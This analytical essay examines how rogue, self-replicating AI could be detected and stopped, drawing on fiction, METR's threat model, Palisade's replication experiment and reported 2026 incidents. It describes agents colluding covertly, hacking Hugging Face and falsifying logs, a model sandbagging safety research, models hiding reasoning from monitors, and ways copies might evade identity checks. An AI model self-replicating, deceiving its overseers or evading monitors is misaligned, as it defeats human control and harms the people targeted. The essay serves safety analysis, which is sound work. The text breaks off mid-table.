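In Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy (2009–2011), a US intelligence unit called WATCH searches the internet for an AI named Webmind. Webmind is spread across the whole network, so WATCH faces much the same problem as if it were hunting an AI that had copied itself. According to Logos con carne's *Sawyer* (2022), a reader's review of the trilogy, Webmind consists of stray data packets that never expire. Each router normally lowers a packet's counter by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, but Webmind's packets have faulty counters. The changing pattern of these packets amounts to a mind.

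In *WWW: Watch* (Sawyer, 2010), WATCH finds Webmind by a different sign. An analyst, Shelton Halleck, notices a data stream travelling from a house in Ontario to the University of Tokyo. It comes from an eye implant that lets a blind teenager, Caitlin Decter, see. Somebody is copying the stream on its way and sending replies in the same peculiar format. Halleck can't trace the other party, because the copied data disappears and the replies seem to come from nowhere.

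A real monitoring program could record those replies. The chapter doesn't explain what led Halleck to one girl's eyesight in all the internet's traffic. It gives no error rate, only his boss's opinion that he isn't prone to false positives.

The two men then wrongly suspect Caitlin of spying, because her father is a physicist and one of his colleagues used to work on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The mistake is reasonable, since spies are far more common than emergent AIs. An official protocol calls for destroying any AI that emerges, or at least making sure it has an off switch, which the internet lacks. WATCH eventually learns that it is dealing with an AI, but by then detection hardly matters, because Webmind deletes the world's spam and emails everybody to introduce itself.

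A real AI needs chips with enough memory to hold its weights, so it couldn't run in stray network packets. Somebody owns those chips and pays for their electricity.

### How copies might pay for themselves

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a more practical version of the problem in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The scenario starts with a capable model that nobody controls any longer. The model may have escaped by itself, a thief may have taken its weights, or its developer may have published them. Copies of the model earn money, spend it on chips and use the chips to run more copies.

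Some copies could do honest remote work. METR also considered fraud, particularly business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from it in 2023. If AI copies took 5% of that, they would have $145 million a year, enough to rent about 11,000 chips year-round at $1.50 an hour per chip.

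Shutting down the copies might fail because they could divide themselves among many small groups of machines. The copies in each group could rent chips under a different false name, or through a different paid helper, and know nothing about the other groups. Police who seized one group would then learn little about the rest. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population growing in this way.

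A larger population is harder to hide, though. The average victim in the FBI's 2023 figures lost about $137,000, so the copies would need more than a thousand victims a year, and each victim could give the police a bank account to trace. Ten copies would need only one victim a year. Enforcers may therefore be able to keep a rogue population small but never eliminate it.

### Palisade's experiment

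In 2024 much of this was conjecture. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, measured the necessary skills separately. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, with ten tries at each task. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the skills together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

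The researchers gave a model one machine, one set of instructions and the address of a second machine, which ran a website with a deliberate security flaw. The model had to break into the second machine, put a set of weights on it and start a copy there. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions.

Only the Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba has published, copied themselves. Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen instead because their own weights aren't public. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well those models can break in and set up a model, but not whether they could get their own weights out of their developers' data centres.

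| Model | Weights it installed | Runs it refused | Runs it attempted | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
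| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. That is fair for Qwen, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It is more generous to GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time and succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. The samples are also small, so Claude Opus 4.6's true success rate, measured over 36 attempts, could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. But Claude's rise from 6% to 81% over nine months of new releases is too large to be chance.

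In a separate test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It put a working copy on a machine in the United States, that copy put another in Finland, and the Finnish copy put one in India, all without human intervention. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

Critics pointed out how much help the models had. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers told the models to replicate and pointed them at machines with known weaknesses. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the result to Live Science as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Air and colleagues concede that their targets had none of the defences a real company would normally add, and that each stored a password where a real website rarely would.

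The experiment also measures only whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try without being asked. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. But a person who wants to release a self-copying AI can instruct it to spread, so the absence of spontaneous attempts offers little protection.

Watkins also argued that large models are too big to spread like an ordinary computer worm, and the article adds that such transfers would look suspicious on a monitored network. The largest Qwen model in the experiment is about 119 gigabytes, and a company that watches its traffic would probably notice that much data arriving at a machine that normally serves web pages. But such a machine rarely has a suitable chip. Companies that do have the chips routinely move large models around, so the transfer is least conspicuous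 where a copy could run. In some runs the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public library, as thousands of legitimate users do, instead of copying them from its own machine.

Developers' safety policies give self-replication less weight than they used to. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has removed it from the list of capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release.

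### Twenty thousand copies in twelve hours

The timing of the chain gives a rough upper bound on how fast copies could spread. If every copy makes one more copy every 50 minutes, the population doubles every 50 minutes:

copies = 2^(minutes ÷ 50)

Twelve hours is 720 minutes, or 14.4 doublings, which gives about 21,600 copies. This assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the copies never run out of machines.

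Relaxing the first assumption already makes a great difference. The table supposes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21,600 |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6's rate) | 5,100 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B's rate) | 60 |
| 6% (Claude Opus 4's rate) | 2 |

The shortage of machines would cut the total further. A copy needs a computer that it can reach over the internet, with a large enough chip and a flaw the model can find. If a million servers are reachable, one in a thousand has a suitable chip, and one in a hundred of those has such a flaw, only ten machines are left and the outbreak stops before its fourth doubling. These fractions are illustrative, but Air and colleagues also think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

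Searching for machines would also leave traces. On these numbers, the copies would have to probe 100,000 servers for each one they could use. Many companies log these probes, but few investigate them because criminals already send so many.

Defenders could not rely on stopping the spread by hand. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. By then, the copies would have filled every machine they could use. The number of usable machines is also likely to grow, because capable models are getting smaller and more companies are buying AI chips. Qwen3.6-27B can already run on a high-end home graphics card.

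### How long OpenAI took to notice

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested how quickly people notice AI agents working together without permission. The models ran on OpenAI's own servers throughout and their weights did not escape, so the company could stop them once it knew it needed to.

The agents were supposed to work separately on training and test tasks, but some began leaving each other notes on a shared internal service. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test used these notes to organise a break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored.

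The table lists the occasions when somebody noticed something, based on OpenAI's August technical report. It counts days from 12 May, when an agent left the first note asking other agents for a missing file.

| Date | Days since first note | Who noticed | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | About 14 | An OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board |
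| 27 June | 46 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual probing of the internal network | Staff traced it to the test but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | 53–54 | OpenAI's security monitoring | The shared service stopped working | OpenAI opened an incident, repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | It contained the attack, told the police and published a notice |
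| 19 July | 68 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual requests involving internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 69 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | They connected the two incidents |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff on duty correctly traced the activity to agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test didn't need to stop. They had completed the first three steps of the enforcement chain but did not intervene. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

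The agents were taking a hacking test, so anyone on duty that day would have expected to see hacking, which makes the decision easier to understand. An alarm is much less informative when permitted activity looks like forbidden activity.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't recognize its significance. When engineers rebuilt the broken service, they wiped the board without understanding what it was for, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

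Hugging Face did better with less information. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and recognised an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know whose it was. The two companies traced the agent to OpenAI by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

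OpenAI had trouble checking that it had shut down all the models responsible, even on machines that it owned and could search at will. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but six days later, on 29 July, they found one more version still running, with little traffic.

The logs weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsifications they saw were small, but investigators usually trust logs to be impartial records, and these agents could alter theirs.

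These agents were also unusually easy to notice. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and earlier activity had knocked out the service they depended on. A single copy working quietly would have been harder to notice.

### Two more cases from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July, mentioned in the first section, left public signs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer was well placed to notice, because maintainers have to read contributions before accepting them. An unfamiliar contributor with several unfamiliar supporters is a warning sign, though many harmless newcomers look similar.

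In October the institute published a follow-up using the same scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. A test may therefore understate what a model would do when it believes nobody is watching.

Anthropic says it has also reviewed about 141,000 of its past test runs. In a review like this, the developer looks for signs in stored records, so the delay in detection is the time between the run and the review. The developer can find patterns that nobody knew to look for at the time, such as agents leaving each other notes, and then add them to its live alarms. It can't find anything in runs it didn't record, or in copies running on somebody else's machines.

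### Choosing a response without knowing the culprit

Hugging Face could contain its intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but a government facing a larger attack might not be able to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times for RAND, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response.

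Participants recommended very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and those responses were incompatible. For example, a government might threaten China with retaliation, but a threat is useless against an AI that has no territory. If the AI is the real culprit, the government may also need China's help to search Chinese data centres, and it would lose that help by retaliating against China.

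Many participants doubted that they could respond effectively if a rogue AI was responsible, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, and its designers chose how far the AI had spread. The finding about attribution is more reliable, because it depends only on the participants' preferences. It also fits the events of 2026, when two companies that were willing to cooperate still needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to find out that they were investigating the same attack.

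### Checking who rents the chips

An enforcer may not have to find every copy if it can make chips hard to obtain. Several proposals would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks already must. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for large AI projects in 2023. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models.

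The checks would be most useful against a large population that pays for its own computers. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 20,000 copies would cost $20,000 to $40,000 an hour. That much money has to pass through many accounts. If each account had a 5% chance of failing a check, a population with 100 accounts would have a 99.4% chance of losing at least one, compared with 40% for a population with ten. After one account failed, investigators could look for others with the same payment details, which is why the copies in METR's scenario keep their groups separate.

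Checking only large customers would miss most of this activity. Renting one chip costs about $700 to $1,500 a month, an ordinary bill for a small business. Some small providers accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address, so if one country imposed a strict rule, the copies would move to a provider in another. Fake accounts are already a problem even for companies with strong reasons to block them, such as Anthropic, which accused its competitors of opening tens of thousands.

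Mistakes would at least be easier to correct than in *Rainbows End*, where revoking shared certificates nearly brought down a library. If a cloud company with a million customers wrongly rejected one in a thousand, a thousand people would have to send in more documents. That would be a burden, especially for people with good reasons for privacy, but it wouldn't leave machines such as forklifts unable to navigate.

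Identity checks are least effective against an AI that uses somebody else's account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that real customers had accidentally exposed on the internet, and one of them took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. Those customers could all have passed an identity check. The cloud company would need to notice that a verified customer had started behaving differently, for example by renting AI chips for the first time at three in the morning, and ask the customer to confirm the activity. Otherwise, the misuse may go unnoticed until the customer gets the monthly bill.

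## AI guardians that watch everything

Several writers have imagined one AI that watches for all the others, because an AI could check every bill, log and camera feed as it arrives. A customer may not notice a strange charge until the end of the month, but this guardian might be fast enough to keep up with copies that double in number in under an hour. It would need a sensor wherever a rogue AI might be, though, and many of these writers say little about the sensors.

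### What a Hub Mind can observe

In Iain M. Banks's novels, superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats of the Culture, a society of about thirty trillion people. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings about ten million kilometres around. Each Orbital has a Hub at its centre, usually controlled by a Mind. According to Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, the Hub helps run transport, factories and maintenance, directs passing ships, and acts as the library and telephone exchange.

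A Hub Mind learns most of what it knows from the systems it runs. If someone on an Orbital tried to build a dangerous machine, the parts would probably come from factories that the Mind supervises and travel on its transport system. The nearest real equivalent is a cloud company, which owns its computers, meters their electricity and runs the network between them. It knows a great deal about its own data centres but almost nothing about anyone else's.

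Minds also choose not to look at everything. They can read people's thoughts, but doing so without permission is one of the Culture's strongest taboos, and other Minds shun a ship called the Grey Area for breaking it. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a foreign agent comes to an Orbital to destroy its Hub, and the plot depends on the Hub Mind's reluctance to read his thoughts.

The Culture saves its closest surveillance for known offenders. Banks explains that it offers each murderer treatment and assigns them a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to prevent another killing. The few Culture AIs that turn out badly can choose redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. These measures avoid the false-alarm problem because the Culture already knows whom to watch, but they can't help it find a rogue AI that nobody has identified.

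### Swarms and secret warships

Banks is less careful about threats from outside. His essay mentions Von Neumann machines, which build copies of themselves and could eventually turn the whole universe into more copies. He thinks they would appear now and then, probably by accident, but wouldn't last long against Minds, who would adjust the machines' software and "make friends". He assumes the Minds would find them but doesn't explain how.

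In *Surface Detail* (2010), containing the same threat is hard work. In a review of the novel, Allbery (2026) describes Restoria, a Culture service that deals with self-replicating swarms. One of its staff, Auppi Unstril, patrols a ring of hundreds of millions of abandoned alien factories, where an infection keeps breaking out. She knows where to look but has too few ships to cover all the factories. The outbreak also keeps Restoria busy while others use the factories to secretly build a war fleet. Auppi is one of the first to die when the war begins, according to the Strange Horizons review.

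In *Excession* (1996), the Minds deceive each other. A small group of them tricks a cruel alien species, the Affront, into seizing some of the Culture's stored warships, which gives the Culture an excuse for war. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes another critic's observation that the Minds carry on the main plot over the humans' heads. A giant ship, the Sleeper Service, has also secretly filled itself with 80,000 warships. The Culture has it followed by another ship, which can't see inside. So even a superintelligent observer may miss something if it is watching an equally intelligent AI from outside.

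### Guardians with named feeds

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) shows unusually clearly how its AI guardians watch people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a programmer named Harold Finch builds the Machine for the US government. It watches security cameras and reads phone calls, emails and official records to predict violent crimes. Finch's team gets only a person's social security number and has to follow that person to find out whether they will be the victim or the attacker. This limits the harm from a mistake, because an alarm leads to an investigation and not directly to an arrest.

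Samaritan, a rival system, has no such limit. Its owners secretly stage a terrorist attack, and the frightened government gives Samaritan access to its surveillance feeds. Samaritan can send killers after anybody it considers a threat, but it still has blind spots. Before it starts, Finch's allies alter its servers so that it ignores seven people's identities. It also takes a long time to find the Machine, which has hidden itself in equipment across the electricity grid. Cameras and phone taps are less useful for finding an AI than for finding people, because an AI has no face and needn't make phone calls.

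The Machine also evades its designer's controls. Finch programs it to delete its memories every night to limit its development, but it sets up a company and hires people to type the memories back in from printouts. Later it moves itself out of the government building that houses it without its owners noticing. An outsider could have spotted either scheme from a company's strange business or a series of equipment shipments, signs like those in *Neuromancer*. But the officials were relying on the Machine to find suspicious behaviour.

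### The gatekeeper and the Nanny

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, imagines a guardian with a much narrower job. The institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes this "gatekeeper" as a superintelligent AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another. Tegmark would give it the least intrusive surveillance technology that works, but doesn't specify what that is. The gatekeeper would need ordinary sensors, unlike Charles Stross's fictional Eschaton, which exists in the future of the people it polices.

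"As little as necessary" could still be a great deal. As training became cheaper, the gatekeeper would face the same problem as treaty inspectors and might end up monitoring homes.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, asks whether a temporary guardian might be humanity's best path to the Singularity, the point at which AI starts changing the world faster than people can follow. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers" that could delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or prevent it permanently. In the encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI*, TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 list a worldwide surveillance network among its components. The Nanny would need sensors, but a "network" could mean anything from traffic meters to cameras in homes.

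The Nanny would also have to reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, stop any technology that might hinder it, and hand over control to another AI at a set time. These requirements may conflict, because the Nanny could decide that its successor, or the people asking it to change its goals, are a hindrance. *Nanny AI* also reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems of programming a "friendly" superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny can't give people much extra time to solve those problems, because people would have to solve them before switching it on.

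That objection is strongest against a guardian that makes its own plans. A program that only classifies network traffic would be much easier to make safe, though it might miss a cleverer AI.

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest encouraged entrants to think about such problems but also made them easy to avoid. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where human-level AI had existed for at least five years without a major war or global catastrophe, and explain how people had kept it safe. Every entry therefore had to describe safeguards that had worked. *Peace Through Prophecy*, a winning entry, relies heavily on better institutions, including prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. A market could pool what many people know about a secret AI project, but somebody would have to observe the project first.

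### A camera around every neck

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more specific about the sensors. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers what might happen if somebody invented a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary policing would not be enough, because some people would use such a bomb even if they were certain to be caught. He describes a system for stopping them, the "High-tech Panopticon".

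Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and an AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to a human "freedom officer". The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

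Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an illustration of how cheap the system might become, not an estimate based on the price of its parts. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than 1% of world GDP at market exchange rates.

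Much of the cost would depend on how often the AI raised an alarm. If an officer takes five minutes to review each alarm and works 1,800 hours a year, a world of eight billion people would need about 370,000 officers to handle one alarm per person per year. It would need 135 million if there were one per person per day.

The tags could catch even a thief running a stolen model at home, because they would record everything on the screen. Bostrom points out that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption. The tags would be far less useful once an AI was copying itself between servers, because nobody would be in front of a camera. The guardian would then need sensors on the computers as well.

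### Bostrom's caveats and his critics

Bostrom deliberately gave the "freedom tag" an Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could misuse the system. He accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. Even if a government built the system but kept it switched off, a later government could turn it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the data, but leaves open how well this would work.

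Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work either, because the system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a more reckless one during a crisis.

Some critics reply that hardly anybody wants to destroy civilisation. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. That estimate may be too high, but one person could be enough to release an AI that copies itself. Other critics worry that the surveillance would create a tyranny or drive more people to violence. This objection is harder to answer, because a worldwide tyranny could last for a very long time and the danger that justified it might never appear.

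A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues in Bostrom's defence that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of threat, such as a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. Bostrom's paper says it offers no judgment on whether such surveillance would be desirable overall. But its policy summary also says that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a *general* ability to handle inventions that make mass destruction easy, so the critics' broader reading has some basis in the text.

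Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A guardian searching for rogue AI could easily have a worse ratio.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose there are 100 million servers in the world and 100 of them run rogue copies. A guardian checks every server with a test that catches 99% of rogue copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless servers. It finds 99 of the copies but also flags about 100,000 harmless servers, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

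A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that the tests are equally accurate and that the guardian flags only servers that fail all of them.

| Number of tests | Rogue copies flagged | Harmless servers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About half |
| Three | 97 | Probably none | Over 99% |

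Making the two tests independent is hard. If both look for unusual network traffic, a start-up that has just begun running its own AI model may fail both. If one in ten of the harmless servers that fail the first test also fails the second, 10,000 false alarms remain and only 1% of alarms are real. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as the traffic from a server and the payment details of whoever rents it, would be better.

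The guardian's response matters as much as its accuracy. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of the 100,000 servers, the job takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine people. That is little work for a single worldwide search, but repeating it every day would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. If the guardian instead switches off every server it flags, it will interrupt 100,000 innocent users, perhaps including hospitals.

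Extra tests also let more rogue copies through. With two tests, the guardian would probably miss two of the hundred copies. If every copy made another every 50 minutes, the fastest rate in the previous section, those two would grow to more than a hundred in under five hours. So the guardian would have to keep searching, and something else, such as the hunter/killer AIs some writers imagine, would have to remove the copies it found.

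These calculations assume that the test's accuracy stays the same. A rogue AI that learned how the test worked could change its behaviour to pass, and engineers may not realise that their 99% detection rate applies only to AIs that weren't trying to evade that test.

### The record of AI monitors

Developers already use AI to watch AI, but only on their own systems. A monitoring model typically reads what another model writes and does, and flags anything suspicious for people to review. It has far better access to the model it watches than a worldwide guardian would have.

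An AI guardian that watches everything can still miss a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

Deliberately poor work is hard to spot because it looks like an honest failure. On matched coding tasks, the model completed less of the work when OpenAI called it safety research than when OpenAI called it research to make AI more capable. A monitor that judges each answer separately could miss a pattern that appears only in the totals.

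OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, though it did not find the exact cause. It said that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. A guardian might have no such doubts about searching for rogue AIs, but if it quietly stopped trying, its reports would look the same as if there were none to find.

Developers can read a model's reasoning, an advantage the Culture's Minds deny themselves. Many models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read this reasoning as well as the model's actions. But when they trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. This method will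 probably stay useful for longer if developers don't penalize models in training for what the monitor finds in their reasoning. They can't ensure this for a stolen model, because the thief controls its training.

### Who checks the guardian

The best argument for an AI guardian is that people are too few and too slow. Nobody could read the logs of 100 million servers, and at the fastest rate of copying, an outbreak would grow about fivefold during even a two-hour wait for a human decision.

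That is a strong case for using AI to detect and sort alarms, but a weaker one for letting it decide how to respond. Different parties can carry out these steps in the enforcement chain, as when Finch's team investigates the numbers the Machine provides. The separation matters most when the guardian's target is a rival. In one episode, the Machine directs the team to a congressman whose death would keep Samaritan from getting the government's feeds. They refuse to kill him, and Samaritan goes online. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the Machine was right, but a guardian that can order a killing based on its own prediction would be hard to stop when it was wrong.

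In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over the broader question of whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied favouring the surrender of human free will, and Axios stood by its report. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

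Finding rogue AI is a task, but an AI guardian that can switch off anybody's computer also has a power that people normally reserve for governments and courts. The more widely it has to search, the more it resembles a government.

People could test a guardian by planting harmless imitation rogue copies and counting how many it reports. If it reported all of 300 imitations, its true miss rate for copies like those would probably be below 1%. But the result would mean little if the guardian could tell the imitations from real rogue copies, and some recent models remark that they are being tested. A second guardian from a different developer could check the first, although the two might conspire, as Minds do in *Excession*.

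The guardian's powers could also depend on how easy its actions are to undo. It might pause a suspicious server for an hour without asking, but need a person's approval to wipe one. Pausing would stop the copies on that server from spreading while the person decided. But with only one test, each worldwide search would still pause about 100,000 harmless servers, so the guardian would need a good second test before anyone gave it even this power.

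## Destroying an AI project before it is finished

Unlike a server that a guardian has paused, a bombed data centre can't be restarted. Whoever destroys an unfinished project also has to judge a danger that doesn't exist yet. Writers often avoid this problem by using time travel.

### Enforcers who know the future

In Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), a nearly godlike AI called the Eschaton forbids time travel that could alter the history leading to its existence. It enforces the rule with exploding stars and asteroid impacts. Because the Eschaton can send information into its past, it can learn of a violation from the consequences and then prevent it. Nobody controls the Eschaton, so the enforcer in this story is itself a rogue AI.

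The Eschaton also works through people. A repressive state called the New Republic plans to send a war fleet through a loop in time, and the Eschaton's agent is Martin Springfield, an engineer the navy has hired to upgrade its engines. His task is to do just enough damage to make the plan look unworkable. He adds a 16-microsecond error to the engine software, and the fleet arrives slightly late.

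Rachel Mansour, a United Nations agent, wants to stop the same plan but knows nothing about the future. She watches the fleet prepare, recruits Martin as an informant without realising who he already works for, and goes aboard as a diplomatic observer. A real intelligence agency could copy her methods but not the Eschaton's.

The heroes of *Terminator 2* (1991) know even more about their target. A reprogrammed machine from 2029 tells Sarah Connor that Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, is developing a processor that will lead to Skynet, the AI that will start a nuclear war on 29 August 1997. Without the machine's help, an inspector would have found only a promising new chip and an engineer who didn't know it was dangerous.

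The heroes also know they must destroy more than the laboratory. Dyson based his work on the arm and processor of an earlier Terminator, so they take both before blowing up the building, then melt them. The visiting Terminator has itself melted too, because engineers could copy its parts. In the 2003 sequel, the military still builds Skynet, but a few years later than it would have.

### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

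Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known real proposal for destroying unfinished AI projects. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME magazine in March 2023, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wanted other governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

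Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* quotes a reply in which Yudkowsky denied that. He meant that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that had not signed the agreement.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a more detailed version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, the book he later wrote with Nate Soares. Under the draft, countries could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if they had "credible evidence" that somebody was developing superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.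 It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the treaty's executive council would review the attack.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limit is aimed at superintelligence, so an enforcer has to prove only that somebody broke the limit. But the limit is low (10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI agreement described earlier), so the first run to break it might be fairly harmless. The treaty's requirement that attacks be "necessary and proportionate" might protect such a project, but someone would still have to judge how dangerous it was.

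The draft treaty also calls pre-emptive attack a form of self-defence and tells members not to retaliate, but countries that never signed have not agreed to this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article knew of no existing treaty that authorises force against a non-member that hasn't attacked first.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can discourage countries from racing to build superintelligence, even before there is a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. In their view, a country racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and uses it against them. They conclude that the rivals will sabotage the project, and that a government that expects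 this has less reason to start one.

They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they give an example of how attacks might escalate.

| Step | What the attacker does | Would the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and breaks into their phones | Probably not |
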